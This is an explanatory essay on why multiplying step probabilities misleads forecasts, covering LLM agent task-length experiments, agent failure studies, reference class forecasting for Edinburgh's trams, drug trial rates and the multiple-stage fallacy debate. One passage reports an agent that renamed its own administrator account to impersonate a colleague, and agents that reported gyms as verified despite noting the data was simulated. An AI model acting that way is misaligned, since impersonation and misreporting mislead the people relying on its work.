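Zhao estimates from METR's newer data that, for GPT-5, two successful runs of a task are about as hard as one successful run of a task 1.4 times as long (95% interval 1.2 to 1.7), which suggests a rising hazard. The base analysis of the newer data gave the same result for nine of the ten models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. But when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people, the result was not clear for any of the ten. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a declining hazard.

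The apparent rise in the hazard could also occur because long tasks are harder from the start. Reading the results as a rising hazard assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. METR's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because each task has only one length and METR records only whether the agent completed it.

### The same steps in a longer task

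Zhao tested the assumption with a task whose steps are easy to check. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies its current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. For example, if the number is 2 and the entries are 3 and 1, the result is 7. Every correct result is between 0 and 9, so the numbers do not grow as the task gets longer. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem.

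In the pilot experiment, Zhao gave 100 such problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ran each one eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Both lengths used the same problems, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the result. The model did worse on the longer version of 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

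Three further experiments used new problems. The third used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and gave it longer tasks because it made almost no mistakes on the short ones. Zhao chose the main tests for each experiment before seeing its results.

| Model and experiment | Lengths compared | Drop in runs with the shared steps right (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
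| Qwen3-8B, second experiment, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, second experiment, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, third experiment, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

Multiplying success rates would have given far too high an estimate of Qwen3-8B's chance of completing 48 steps. In the pilot, the model completed the 24-step task 87% of the time, and squaring that gives a 76% chance for 48 steps. Zhao's published figures imply that it got all 48 right in at most 22% of runs. Some of the shortfall comes from extra mistakes in the first half, but the model also did much worse in the second half than in the first.

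Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the 48-step lists but asked for only the first 24 results, the model still did much worse than with 24-step lists. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), too few to overload the model. The model may have had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or made more mistakes because it wrote out more reasoning. Zhao could not separate these explanations. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the effect, and asking for more steps seemed to matter too.

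In the third experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The error rate fell back to about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. A project manager could likewise split a long job into short ones, but someone would have to check each intermediate result before the next job started.

A step's success rate in a short task can't be assumed to hold in a longer plan. The chain rule still applies, but each probability in it must be the step's chance of success within that plan, given all the instructions and earlier work the agent will have in its context. If each step succeeds 99% of the time alone but 98% of the time in a long task, the chance of completing 69 steps falls from 50% to 25%.

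Shared difficulty makes the naive product of the steps' success rates too low, while a lower per-step success rate in longer tasks makes it too high. For a new kind of task, a forecaster may not know which effect is larger without testing the agent on full-length tasks.

Zhao's experiments tested two fairly small models on one artificial task that involved no tool use or actions. The results show that the assumption can fail, but not how badly it fails for current agents doing software work. METR could measure this by generating tasks of several lengths that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

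### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

Multiplying step success rates also treats every mistake as final. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake. Its chance of success then falls below one half at 693 steps instead of 69. But an unrepaired mistake can also cause others, because the agent bases its later decisions on it.

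*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Counting each of those turns as a separate failure would make little sense, since they all followed from the same early mistakes.

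Wang and colleagues had the AI model Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In half the runs, the mistake that led to the failure occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 74 of the 95, the agents kept the resulting false belief or bad plan and used it again.

The agents often had the information they needed to recover. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent, for example, noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

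The agents noticed a problem and responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough for them to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agents would probably have repeated it.

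The study cannot show how often agents recover, because it includes only failed runs and so leaves out most runs in which the agent repaired all its mistakes. Even this sample has signs of recovery. Human reviewers had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of these Claude placed the start of the failure later than they did. In most of the 11, the agent had repaired the marked mistake and then failed because of another one. Claude's judgments are uncertain, since Wang and colleagues did not have people repeat its work. It chose the same step as the reviewers, or one next to it, in 59% of cases.

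Some failures came from the surrounding software rather than from the agents' mistakes. In a larger set of 58 failed runs by one of the systems, 26 included a crash when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the software running the experiment then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The reviewers had blamed most of those 25 failures on an agent that was not involved in the crash. A forecaster who used their labels to estimate how often each agent makes mistakes would count one software fault as many separate agent errors.

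## Reference classes for large projects

A large project such as a railway is built only once, so forecasters can't measure its success rate over repeated attempts, as researchers can when they run an AI agent on the same task many times. They can instead look up what happened to similar finished projects, an approach called the outside view. Planners more often take the inside view, in which they list the project's parts, estimate each one and combine the results.

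The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people neglect the record of similar cases, and that this is perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' guesses of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

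The expert's figures already reflected the dependence between the steps. If a weak team wrote slowly, tested its lessons late and then lost its sponsor, all of that affected how long the project took or whether it finished. A forecaster who uses such a record doesn't need a conditional probability for each step, or even a list of the steps. The record also reflects problems no planner would have thought to list.

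### A forecast for a tram extension

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The UK Department for Transport adopted it in 2004. The forecaster chooses a class of similar finished projects, calculates how far each one exceeded its cost estimate, and decides whether the new project is more or less risky than the class. The funder then chooses an acceptable risk of going over budget and adds the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the estimated cost.

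Edinburgh's council commissioned such a forecast for a tram extension from York Place to Newhaven, which it approved in 2019. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* started with 152 light rail projects from around the world. Overruns did not differ significantly by region, line length or project age. Extensions, however, had lower overruns than entirely new lines, so the forecast used only the 89 extensions.

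Half of these had gone over their estimates by more than about 17%, after removing inflation. The Newhaven project had a base cost of £164.1 million, which gives the following budgets:

| Accepted chance of going over budget | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | £192 million |
| 39% | 26% | £207 million |
| 20% | 57% | £258 million |
| 10% | 86% | £305 million |
| 5% | 104% | £335 million |

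The council had set aside £43.2 million for risk, the 26% in the second row. The forecasters thought the project might be less risky than others in its class because its design was well advanced and an earlier project had moved some of the underground pipes and cables. But they could not quantify the difference, so they left the estimate at 39%. The government guidance they followed warns that adjusting for such differences relies partly on intuition and can reintroduce optimism.

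The extension opened in June 2023, about a month before the median completion date in the forecast. RailTech's *Edinburgh Tram project launches much anticipated extension* (2023) reported that the project had kept to its £207.3 million budget. But City of Edinburgh Council had still not settled the main contractor's final account in April 2024, according to its *Edinburgh Tram York Place to Newhaven Project Delivery* (2024). Even a final cost within budget would be weak evidence for or against the method, because the forecast gave that result a 61% chance.

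Flyvbjerg suggests the 50% uplift, which here is the median overrun of 17%, for a funder with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But this uplift can leave the funder short of money. The average overrun among the 89 projects was 32%, much higher than the median, because a few overruns were very large. A funder who added only 17% to every budget would run out on average, however many projects it had. Savings also cannot offset overruns if a rise in steel prices increases the cost of every project. A reference class captures the dependence between the steps of one project, but not between projects under way at the same time.

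### Edinburgh's first tram line

The same city's first tram line shows what can happen without this check. Its December 2007 business case estimated that a line from the airport to Newhaven would cost £498 million, with £545 million of funding available. The council expected the line to open by the summer of 2011. A shorter line ending at York Place opened in May 2014 at a reported cost of £776.7 million, according to The Edinburgh Reporter (2023), which published a statement by Lord Hardie, the chair of the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry. The inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* put the full cost at about £835.7 million, after adding borrowing and other costs that the council had left out.

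The forecast was an inside view. Staff at tie, the council-owned company that ran the project, listed the risks and estimated how likely each one was and what it would cost. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random outcome for every risk and adds up the costs, many times over. From the results they set a risk allowance of just under £49 million, which was supposed to be enough 90% of the time.

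The allowance was based on the assumption that designers would finish their work, and another contractor would move most of the pipes and cables, before the main construction began. Neither happened in time. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* explains that the construction contract listed these assumptions, and that tie had to pay more if they were wrong. A late design could therefore raise the price of many pieces of work at once.

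When tie signed the contract in May 2008, the pipe and cable work was already behind schedule. The budget included a general allowance for delay, but nothing specifically for the delay this work would cause to the main construction. The pipe and cable work itself went about £50 million over budget, and tie had allowed only about £8.5 million for its risks. *The Inquiry Report*, from the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, recommends that if such assumptions fail on a future light rail project, its promoters should wait, or prepare a new business case, before signing a construction contract.

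A reference class was available in the 2004 government guidance, which recommended raising cost estimates for rail projects by 40% for a 50% risk of going over budget, or by 57% for a 20% risk. That year the engineering firm Arup used these figures to review another planned tram line in Edinburgh. It found that the promoters needed to raise their estimate from about £320 million to £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

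In 2005, however, tie used older guidance and put its project in a category made up of road projects, which had an uplift of 44%. The available funding could cover that, but not the 57% uplift for rail. A risk manager told the inquiry that a higher allowance would have made the project hard to deliver or alarmed its funders. The 2007 business case added no uplift, on the grounds that tie had already analysed the risks thoroughly.

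Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, calculated that the line went 52% over its estimate after inflation. This is between the two rail uplifts in the 2004 guidance, so the overrun was fairly ordinary for a rail project. The comparison makes tie's result look better than it was, because the money paid for only part of the planned line. Among 63 light rail projects, Flyvbjerg and Budzier classed only overruns of 143% or more as outliers. They wrote that such extreme overruns typically come from several problems at once rather than a single catastrophe.

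### How often projects meet their targets

Other kinds of project also cost more than planned. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of research on the method, collected average overruns from earlier studies:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Dams | 96% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 40% |

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate researchers compare with the final cost. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) use the budget at the time of the decision to build, because they want to know whether decision makers had accurate information. Their critics Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contract signing, which usually gives a smaller overrun. A forecaster should use the same kind of estimate for the new project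 as for the reference class.

The data also cover only projects with usable records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the published overruns are therefore too low, because well-documented projects are probably better managed and managers of bad projects may hide their figures.

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that of more than 16,000 projects, 47.9% kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. So only about 18% of the projects that kept to budget were also on time, and about 6% of those that met both targets also delivered their benefits.

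These figures don't show whether the naive product would be too high or too low. For cost and time, we would also need the share of all projects that finished on schedule, whatever they cost. That share could be anywhere from 8.5% to 60.6%, depending on how cost and time are related. If it was below about 18%, projects that kept to budget were more likely than others to be on time; if it was higher, they were less likely, perhaps because managers often pay extra to save time.

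Budget, schedule and benefits are also criteria of success, while the steps of an all-needed plan must all happen for it to work at all. A tram line that opens three years late still carries passengers. The 0.5% figure is therefore not the chance that a large project will work, and using it that way would be far too pessimistic.

### Correlated costs and parallel work

Planners who estimate a project's cost from its parts can make a similar mistake to multiplying step probabilities. Suppose a project has 100 items that are each expected to cost £1 million, with a standard deviation of £300,000. If the correlation between the costs of any two items is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is:

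£300,000 × √(100 × (1 + 99ρ))

If the costs are independent, this is £3 million, because items that cost more than expected are mostly offset by items that cost less. If the correlation between them is 0.2, it is £13.7 million, or 4.6 times as much. This correlation is fairly weak, and could come from wages or bad weather that affect many items slightly.

If the total follows a bell curve, the chance that the project costs more than £110 million is about 1 in 2,300 under independence but 23% with the correlation. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the planner needs £111.5 million instead of £102.5 million.

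Dividing an estimate into more items makes the total look more certain if the planner assumes the items are independent, but it doesn't reduce the real risk. If the planner splits the same project into 10,000 items with the same relative uncertainty, the standard deviation under independence falls to £0.3 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between items, it is still £13.4 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier note that Monte Carlo simulations can include correlations between risks, but the planner still has to estimate them.

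Correlation does not change the expected total, which is £100 million in every case. It can explain why some projects go far over budget, but not why rail projects cost 40% more than planned on average. That average overrun must come from item estimates that are too low or items missing from the list.

Schedules are different because some work happens in parallel. Suppose a project can open only when five independent work streams have all finished, and each takes 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of two months. One of the five is usually slow, so the average opening date is 14.3 months after the start, even though no single estimate was too optimistic. Project planners call this merge bias.

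Correlation reduces this delay, because a good year for one stream is then usually a good year for the others. If the same five pieces of work were done in sequence, correlation would leave the average total at 60 months but make very long delays more likely.

| Correlation between durations | Five streams in parallel: average time to opening | In parallel: chance of opening within 14 months | Five in sequence: chance of taking more than 70 months |
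|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 months | 42% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 13.6 months | 59% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 12 months | 84% | 16% |

In the parallel case, every stream must succeed, so positive dependence helps. The table is based on each stream's own chances staying the same, but in Edinburgh they changed because late pipe and cable work also delayed the main construction. The correct response was to expect the construction to take longer and the two kinds of work to run late together.

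### Success rates in drug development

Drug developers can often multiply recorded success rates safely. A new drug usually has to pass three phases of human trials and then get a regulator's approval. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) reports that 64.5% of drugs in phase 1 went on to phase 2, and 32.4% of those in phase 2 to phase 3. Companies applied for approval of 60.1% of the drugs in phase 3, and regulators approved 83.2% of those applications. Multiplying the four rates gives a 10.4% chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market.

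This works because the success rate for each phase counts only drugs that reached that phase, so it is already the conditional probability that the chain rule requires. Suppose half of all drugs act on the right biological target and pass each of three phases 80% of the time, while the rest pass each phase 20% of the time. The first phase removes most of the second group, so the recorded success rates rise from 50% to 68% and then 76%. Their product is 26%, which is the correct probability of passing all three phases. Multiplying the marginal probabilities, which are 50% for every phase, would give only 12.5%.

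Multiplying the recorded success rates for each phase can still mislead, because the drugs in phase 3 in a given year started phase 1 years earlier. The result is accurate only if success rates and the mix of drugs stay roughly the same. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, reduced this problem by following each drug through its trials for each disease. Where the record of a middle phase was missing, they inferred it from the later one. They found that 13.8% of all programmes led to approval, but only 3.4% of those in cancer. A company developing a cancer drug should therefore use the lower figure. If it has two drugs aimed at the same target, both may fail for the same reason, and the success rate for a single drug does not show this risk.

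### Tests of the method, and the dispute over bias

Chantal Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference class forecasting and found substantial evidence that the method improves cost estimates, but the results were mixed and many of the studies were small. Cantarelli co-wrote the reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, and Jeffrey Pinto, another of the reviewers, has written with Love.

Some of the better evidence comes from construction. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, using reference classes made cost forecasts more accurate, especially before the detailed design was ready. In another study, of 23 projects, the method did better than both Monte Carlo simulation and a standard technique that extrapolates from a project's progress so far. In an earlier test on a single project, the method did better only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the new one.

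One comparison favoured reference classes over Monte Carlo simulation, but it used British projects for one method and American projects for the other, so differences between the countries could explain the result. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found that the existing method worked well enough. In data on dismantling nine American nuclear plants, traditional estimates could do better at moderate levels of confidence, but reference classes tended to do better at high levels.

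More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that using reference classes would have stopped some loss-making projects, but also some worthwhile ones. Cantarelli and colleagues want more research on what happens after a project gets a larger budget. Contractors may spend the extra money because it is available, and planners who expect an uplift may lower their first estimate to offset it.

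Researchers also disagree about why projects go over budget. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate underestimates by people who want their projects approved. He argues that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and would shrink as forecasters learned from experience. The cost estimates in his data, which span 70 years, were too low more often than too high and did not become more accurate.

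Love and others put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting. They point out that some estimators are too pessimistic, and that most estimates for large projects are made by teams, whose members may correct one another's biases. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, in *The C-BA method* (2025), conclude from the wider debate that no single explanation accounts for all projects.

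Merge bias weakens part of Flyvbjerg's argument, at least for schedules. A planner who estimates every work stream without bias, but expects the project to open when an average stream finishes, will be late much more often than early. This planner has made a mistake about probability but has not been optimistic or dishonest about any part of the work. Merge bias cannot explain cost overruns, because the expected total cost is the sum of the expected individual costs, however they are correlated.

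For someone who only wants a forecast, the cause of past overruns matters less than whether it will continue. If planners underestimate the next project as much as they did the earlier ones, the usual uplift will be about right. The cause matters more to someone who wants to reduce overruns. Better training may help with honest mistakes, but Flyvbjerg thinks deliberate underestimates call for independent reviews and penalties.

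### When nothing similar has happened

Narrowing a reference class makes its projects more like the new one, but may leave too few to give reliable figures. In their Edinburgh report, Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 projects. The choice of class also gives planners room to get the answer they want, as tie's use of a category based on roads shows. Mariani and colleagues propose letting a computer group past projects by their features, and tested this on 90 very large ones, though people still have to decide which features to include.

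New technology makes it harder to choose a reference class. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so one group of researchers cited by Cantarelli and colleagues recommends comparing a planned one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Flyvbjerg points out that most projects are new only to the people planning them and use familiar technology. But he accepts that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

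Some questions about AI development have a close reference class. A forecaster can estimate when a data centre will open by looking at other data centres, or whether an agent will finish a programming task by looking at its results on similar tasks. But there are no finished cases of an AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that people do now. A forecaster could compare it with electricity and other technologies that changed the whole economy, with other ambitious scientific goals, or with earlier predictions about AI. Each of these classes leaves out something important that the others include, and they can lead to very different forecasts.

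Tom Davidson tried several such classes in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), including technologies that researchers were explicitly trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. He estimated an 8% chance that by 2036 AI would be able to do virtually any mental task that people can, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems already were to that goal. Forecasters now have far more of this evidence, so his figures are more useful for showing how much the choice of class matters than as a current forecast.

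A forecaster who is unsure which reference class is right can give each one a weight. Because a class that is the right comparison for one step is also right for the others, the forecaster should apply the weights to the plan as a whole, by estimating its chance of success within each class and then taking the weighted average.

A forecaster can also split an unprecedented event into parts that have precedents and find a reference class for each. For example, they might use one set of cases for how quickly companies adopt new technology and another for how well governments regulate it. This gives a marginal probability for each part, but the forecaster still has to estimate the dependence between the parts, which a class of finished projects would have included automatically.

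## The multiple-stage fallacy and how people judge combined probabilities

When no good reference class exists, forecasters often split an event into stages and judge the probability of each one. Nate Silver did this in August 2015 to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He named six stages Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying these gives 1 in 64, or about 2%.

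In Fortune, Morris (2016) reported that Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance of the nomination in early January 2016. That was about double what the original method implied. Even with two stages behind him, Trump would have had to pass four more at 50% each, for a 6% chance. By late March, he had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance at about 74%. He went on to win the nomination.

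Silver reviewed his forecast that May. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he also admitted the early odds had not come from a statistical model. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), Sam Wang agreed with him on that point. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang wrote that the six-stage theory had committed Silver's site to a wrong path.

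At 70% per stage instead of 50%, the product is 12%, which is within the range Silver later thought right. An error of 20 percentage points at each stage was therefore enough to make the answer more than seven times too low.

### Yudkowsky's objections and the replies

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, used Silver's forecast as an example of a general mistake. People list many stages, give each a probability, multiply the probabilities, and trust the small resulting number. Writing in March 2016, when Trump still had two stages to go, Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast might have been reasonable the previous August. But he objected to how Silver had reached it, and advised people never to reason this way.

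Yudkowsky mainly objected that people use marginal probabilities where they need conditional ones. To judge the last two stages, Silver had to imagine a world in which Trump had already got through the first four. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015.

This is an objection to Silver's numbers, since the chain rule is always true. The market price gives a rough idea of how much those numbers mattered. If we replace Silver's combined 25% for the last two stages with 74% and leave the first four alone, the forecast rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. Reaching 12% would also require raising the first four stages to about 63% each. But the price is an imperfect guide, because by March the bettors also knew how large Trump's victories had been and which opponents he had left.

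Yudkowsky was harshest on the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and had explained this in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed.

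Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He thought that even people who know they need conditional probabilities update too little, because imagining four victories changes their minds less than seeing them would. Kaufman agreed that this was a weakness of the method and a reason to trust its results less, but he had tried to allow for it. For instance, he thought simulating his brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a society able to scan it would probably have very cheap computers.

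A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why such adjustments are difficult. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and most of the later steps would then be more likely to succeed too. To adjust his estimates properly, Kaufman would have had to look for such explanations at each of about thirty steps.

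Success at one stage can also be evidence against success at the next. Suppose a team building an AI system has passed three stages by fixing a problem at each, but only after the problem appeared. An observer should then be less confident that the team will stop a fourth problem before it does harm. A forecaster therefore has to imagine how the team passed the earlier stages, not just that it passed them.

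Yudkowsky also objected that people overlook other routes to the same outcome. If Trump had two independent ways to pass each of six stages, each with a 50% chance of working, his chance at each stage would be 75%, and the product would be 18% instead of 1.6%. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Kaufman denied that it mattered in his own, because he saw only one likely route to revival. He put the chance of reviving a frozen body directly, without scanning and simulating the brain, at less than 0.1%.

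Yudkowsky also argued that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. In March 2016, the market's 74% chance of Trump's nomination implied something like a 90% chance that he would win enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky wrote that those figures would have sounded overconfident without the market.

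The table shows how large this effect can be when a forecaster splits an event with a 50% chance into stages, each with the same probability given the earlier ones. The forecaster moves each correct conditional probability part of the way towards 50%, then multiplies the results.

| Number of stages | Correct probability of each stage | Answer if the forecaster moves a tenth of the way | Answer if the forecaster moves halfway |
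|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 47% | 36% |
| 5 | 87% | 40% | 15% |
| 10 | 93% | 31% | 4% |
| 20 | 97% | 19% | 0.2% |

One commenter doubted that this happens often, and worried more about people being overconfident in badly thought-out models. But the two problems can occur together, because a forecaster who cautiously keeps every stage's probability too close to 50% can end up far too confident that the whole event won't happen. If the correct probabilities for the stages are below 50%, the same caution makes the combined estimate too high.

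A sceptic can exploit this by listing more stages. Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up, and that he would have done so if the result had been high enough. But he admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He reduced this in a second version after other people helped him check the list.

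### How much the examples prove

Silver's forecast is weak evidence against multiplying stages in general. Trump's victory was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% one, so it counts against the lower figure. But events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky chose this example after the forecast had gone badly. As Kaufman pointed out, two examples are too few to judge a method, and nobody knows how his own cryonics forecast will turn out.

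Kaufman's evidence in favour of the method came from companies that estimate how many people will buy something online. They multiply the share of visitors who open a product page by the share of those who then add the product to their basket, and so on. He said these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. As with the success rates of drug trials, each recorded rate is already conditional on completing the earlier steps. It is much less clear that the method works when forecasters have to imagine the conditional probabilities.

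Someone quoted in a comment under Yudkowsky's post said that the top forecasters used the method all the time and didn't consider it inaccurate. This person had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that identified unusually accurate forecasters. The report is second-hand and includes no scores, so we can't tell from it whether those forecasters would have done better or worse without the method, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to use it.

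Some readers also disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having many stages, without finding a mistake in any of them.

### Trusting a rival's view of the world

A later essay on the same dispute put less weight on overlooked routes and more on the difficulty of imagining a surprise. People rely on the same habits of thought when they judge different stages. For example, someone who expects sudden change may give high probabilities to several stages of an argument about AI, while someone who expects gradual change may give low ones. If the early stages go against a forecaster's expectations, that is evidence against the habit behind all the estimates. But people who imagine a surprise usually revise their view of that one event and keep the habit. The writer was 75% confident that the essay's claims were largely correct.

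The essay adds that forecasters often do these calculations because somebody else disagrees with them. Each stage that surprises the forecaster is then evidence for the other person's view. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to do the same with Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated. The losses are a reason to trust the market more, though they provide no information about Boeing in particular.

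Allowing even a small chance that a rival forecaster is right can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six stages a 50% chance, and a rival gives each one 95%. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is right, the chance of passing all six stages is 8.8%, more than five times the 1.6% that the forecaster's own figures give. After four successes, the rival is more likely than not to be right, and the chance of passing the next stage is 77%.

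The writer supported the argument with a theorem about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates more. Its probabilities behave like prices in a market that no fast trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit. Suppose a fast algorithm produces an endless list of statements that are consistent with the reasoner's axioms. If the reasoner assumes all the statements so far are true, its probability for the next one approaches 100% as the list grows. This happens even if it would have found each statement unlikely on its own and none logically implies another.

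This supports the idea that a good reasoner can learn to trust a source without understanding it. But the theorem describes only what happens as the list grows without limit, so it doesn't show how much to trust a source after four or five successes. Unlike the items on the theorem's list, the stages of a plan are also not guaranteed to keep coming true.

The essay's data are weaker still. They come from experts who reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI takeover and gave a probability for each of its premises. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high ones to others. This looked statistically significant in a simple test, but the writer thought readers should put almost no trust in the result, partly because the correlations were not independent of one another. These differences between reviewers also suggest only that one outlook shapes many of a person's answers.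 They can't show that any reviewer got the conditional probabilities wrong.

One argument against long chains of probabilities has the flaw it is meant to expose. It assumes that a skilled forecaster has a 90% chance of not setting the first of six probabilities too low, an 80% chance for the second, and so on down to 50%. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance that none of the six is too low, which the argument treats as the chance that the forecaster's model is correct. But a forecaster who is good at the first estimate is probably good at the others, and an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low.

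### Long lists of alternatives

The opposite mistake is to make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Suppose a project can fail in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance. The project then has a 10% chance of failing, but a forecaster who assigns 5% to each way, reluctant to go lower, would estimate 50%.

People rarely write out such a sum. They more often say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to conclude that it is probable. That can be a good argument, but only if the individual probabilities are not too high.

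Kaufman gives an example of how to check for this error. Someone might say that the chance of going to war is 50%, and that the chances of war with Russia and war with China are also 50% each. These figures are consistent only if the two wars would always happen together and no other war is possible. If the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75%.

Listing too many ways a plan can fail and listing too many steps it needs are often the same mistake, because each required step is also a possible failure. If a plan needs thirty steps and a forecaster slightly overestimates each one's chance of failure, the estimate of the plan's chance of success comes out much too low. This happened with Kaufman's "other" categories.

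### Experiments on combined events

Experiments have mostly found that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance.

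People made the opposite error when they needed only one success in several tries. Most preferred a single draw with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red, even though the seven tries gave them a 52% chance.

A likely explanation is anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. People start from 90% and don't reduce it enough for seven draws, or start from 10% and don't raise it enough. The choices show the direction of the error but not its size, because the bets differed by only two percentage points.

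Bar-Hillel's results are compatible with Yudkowsky's claims. People in the experiment knew the probability of each draw and judged the combined probability by intuition, a method that tends to make a plan look too likely. In a staged forecast, people judge each stage by intuition and calculate the combined probability. This can make a plan look too unlikely if they judge the stages too cautiously or treat them as independent.

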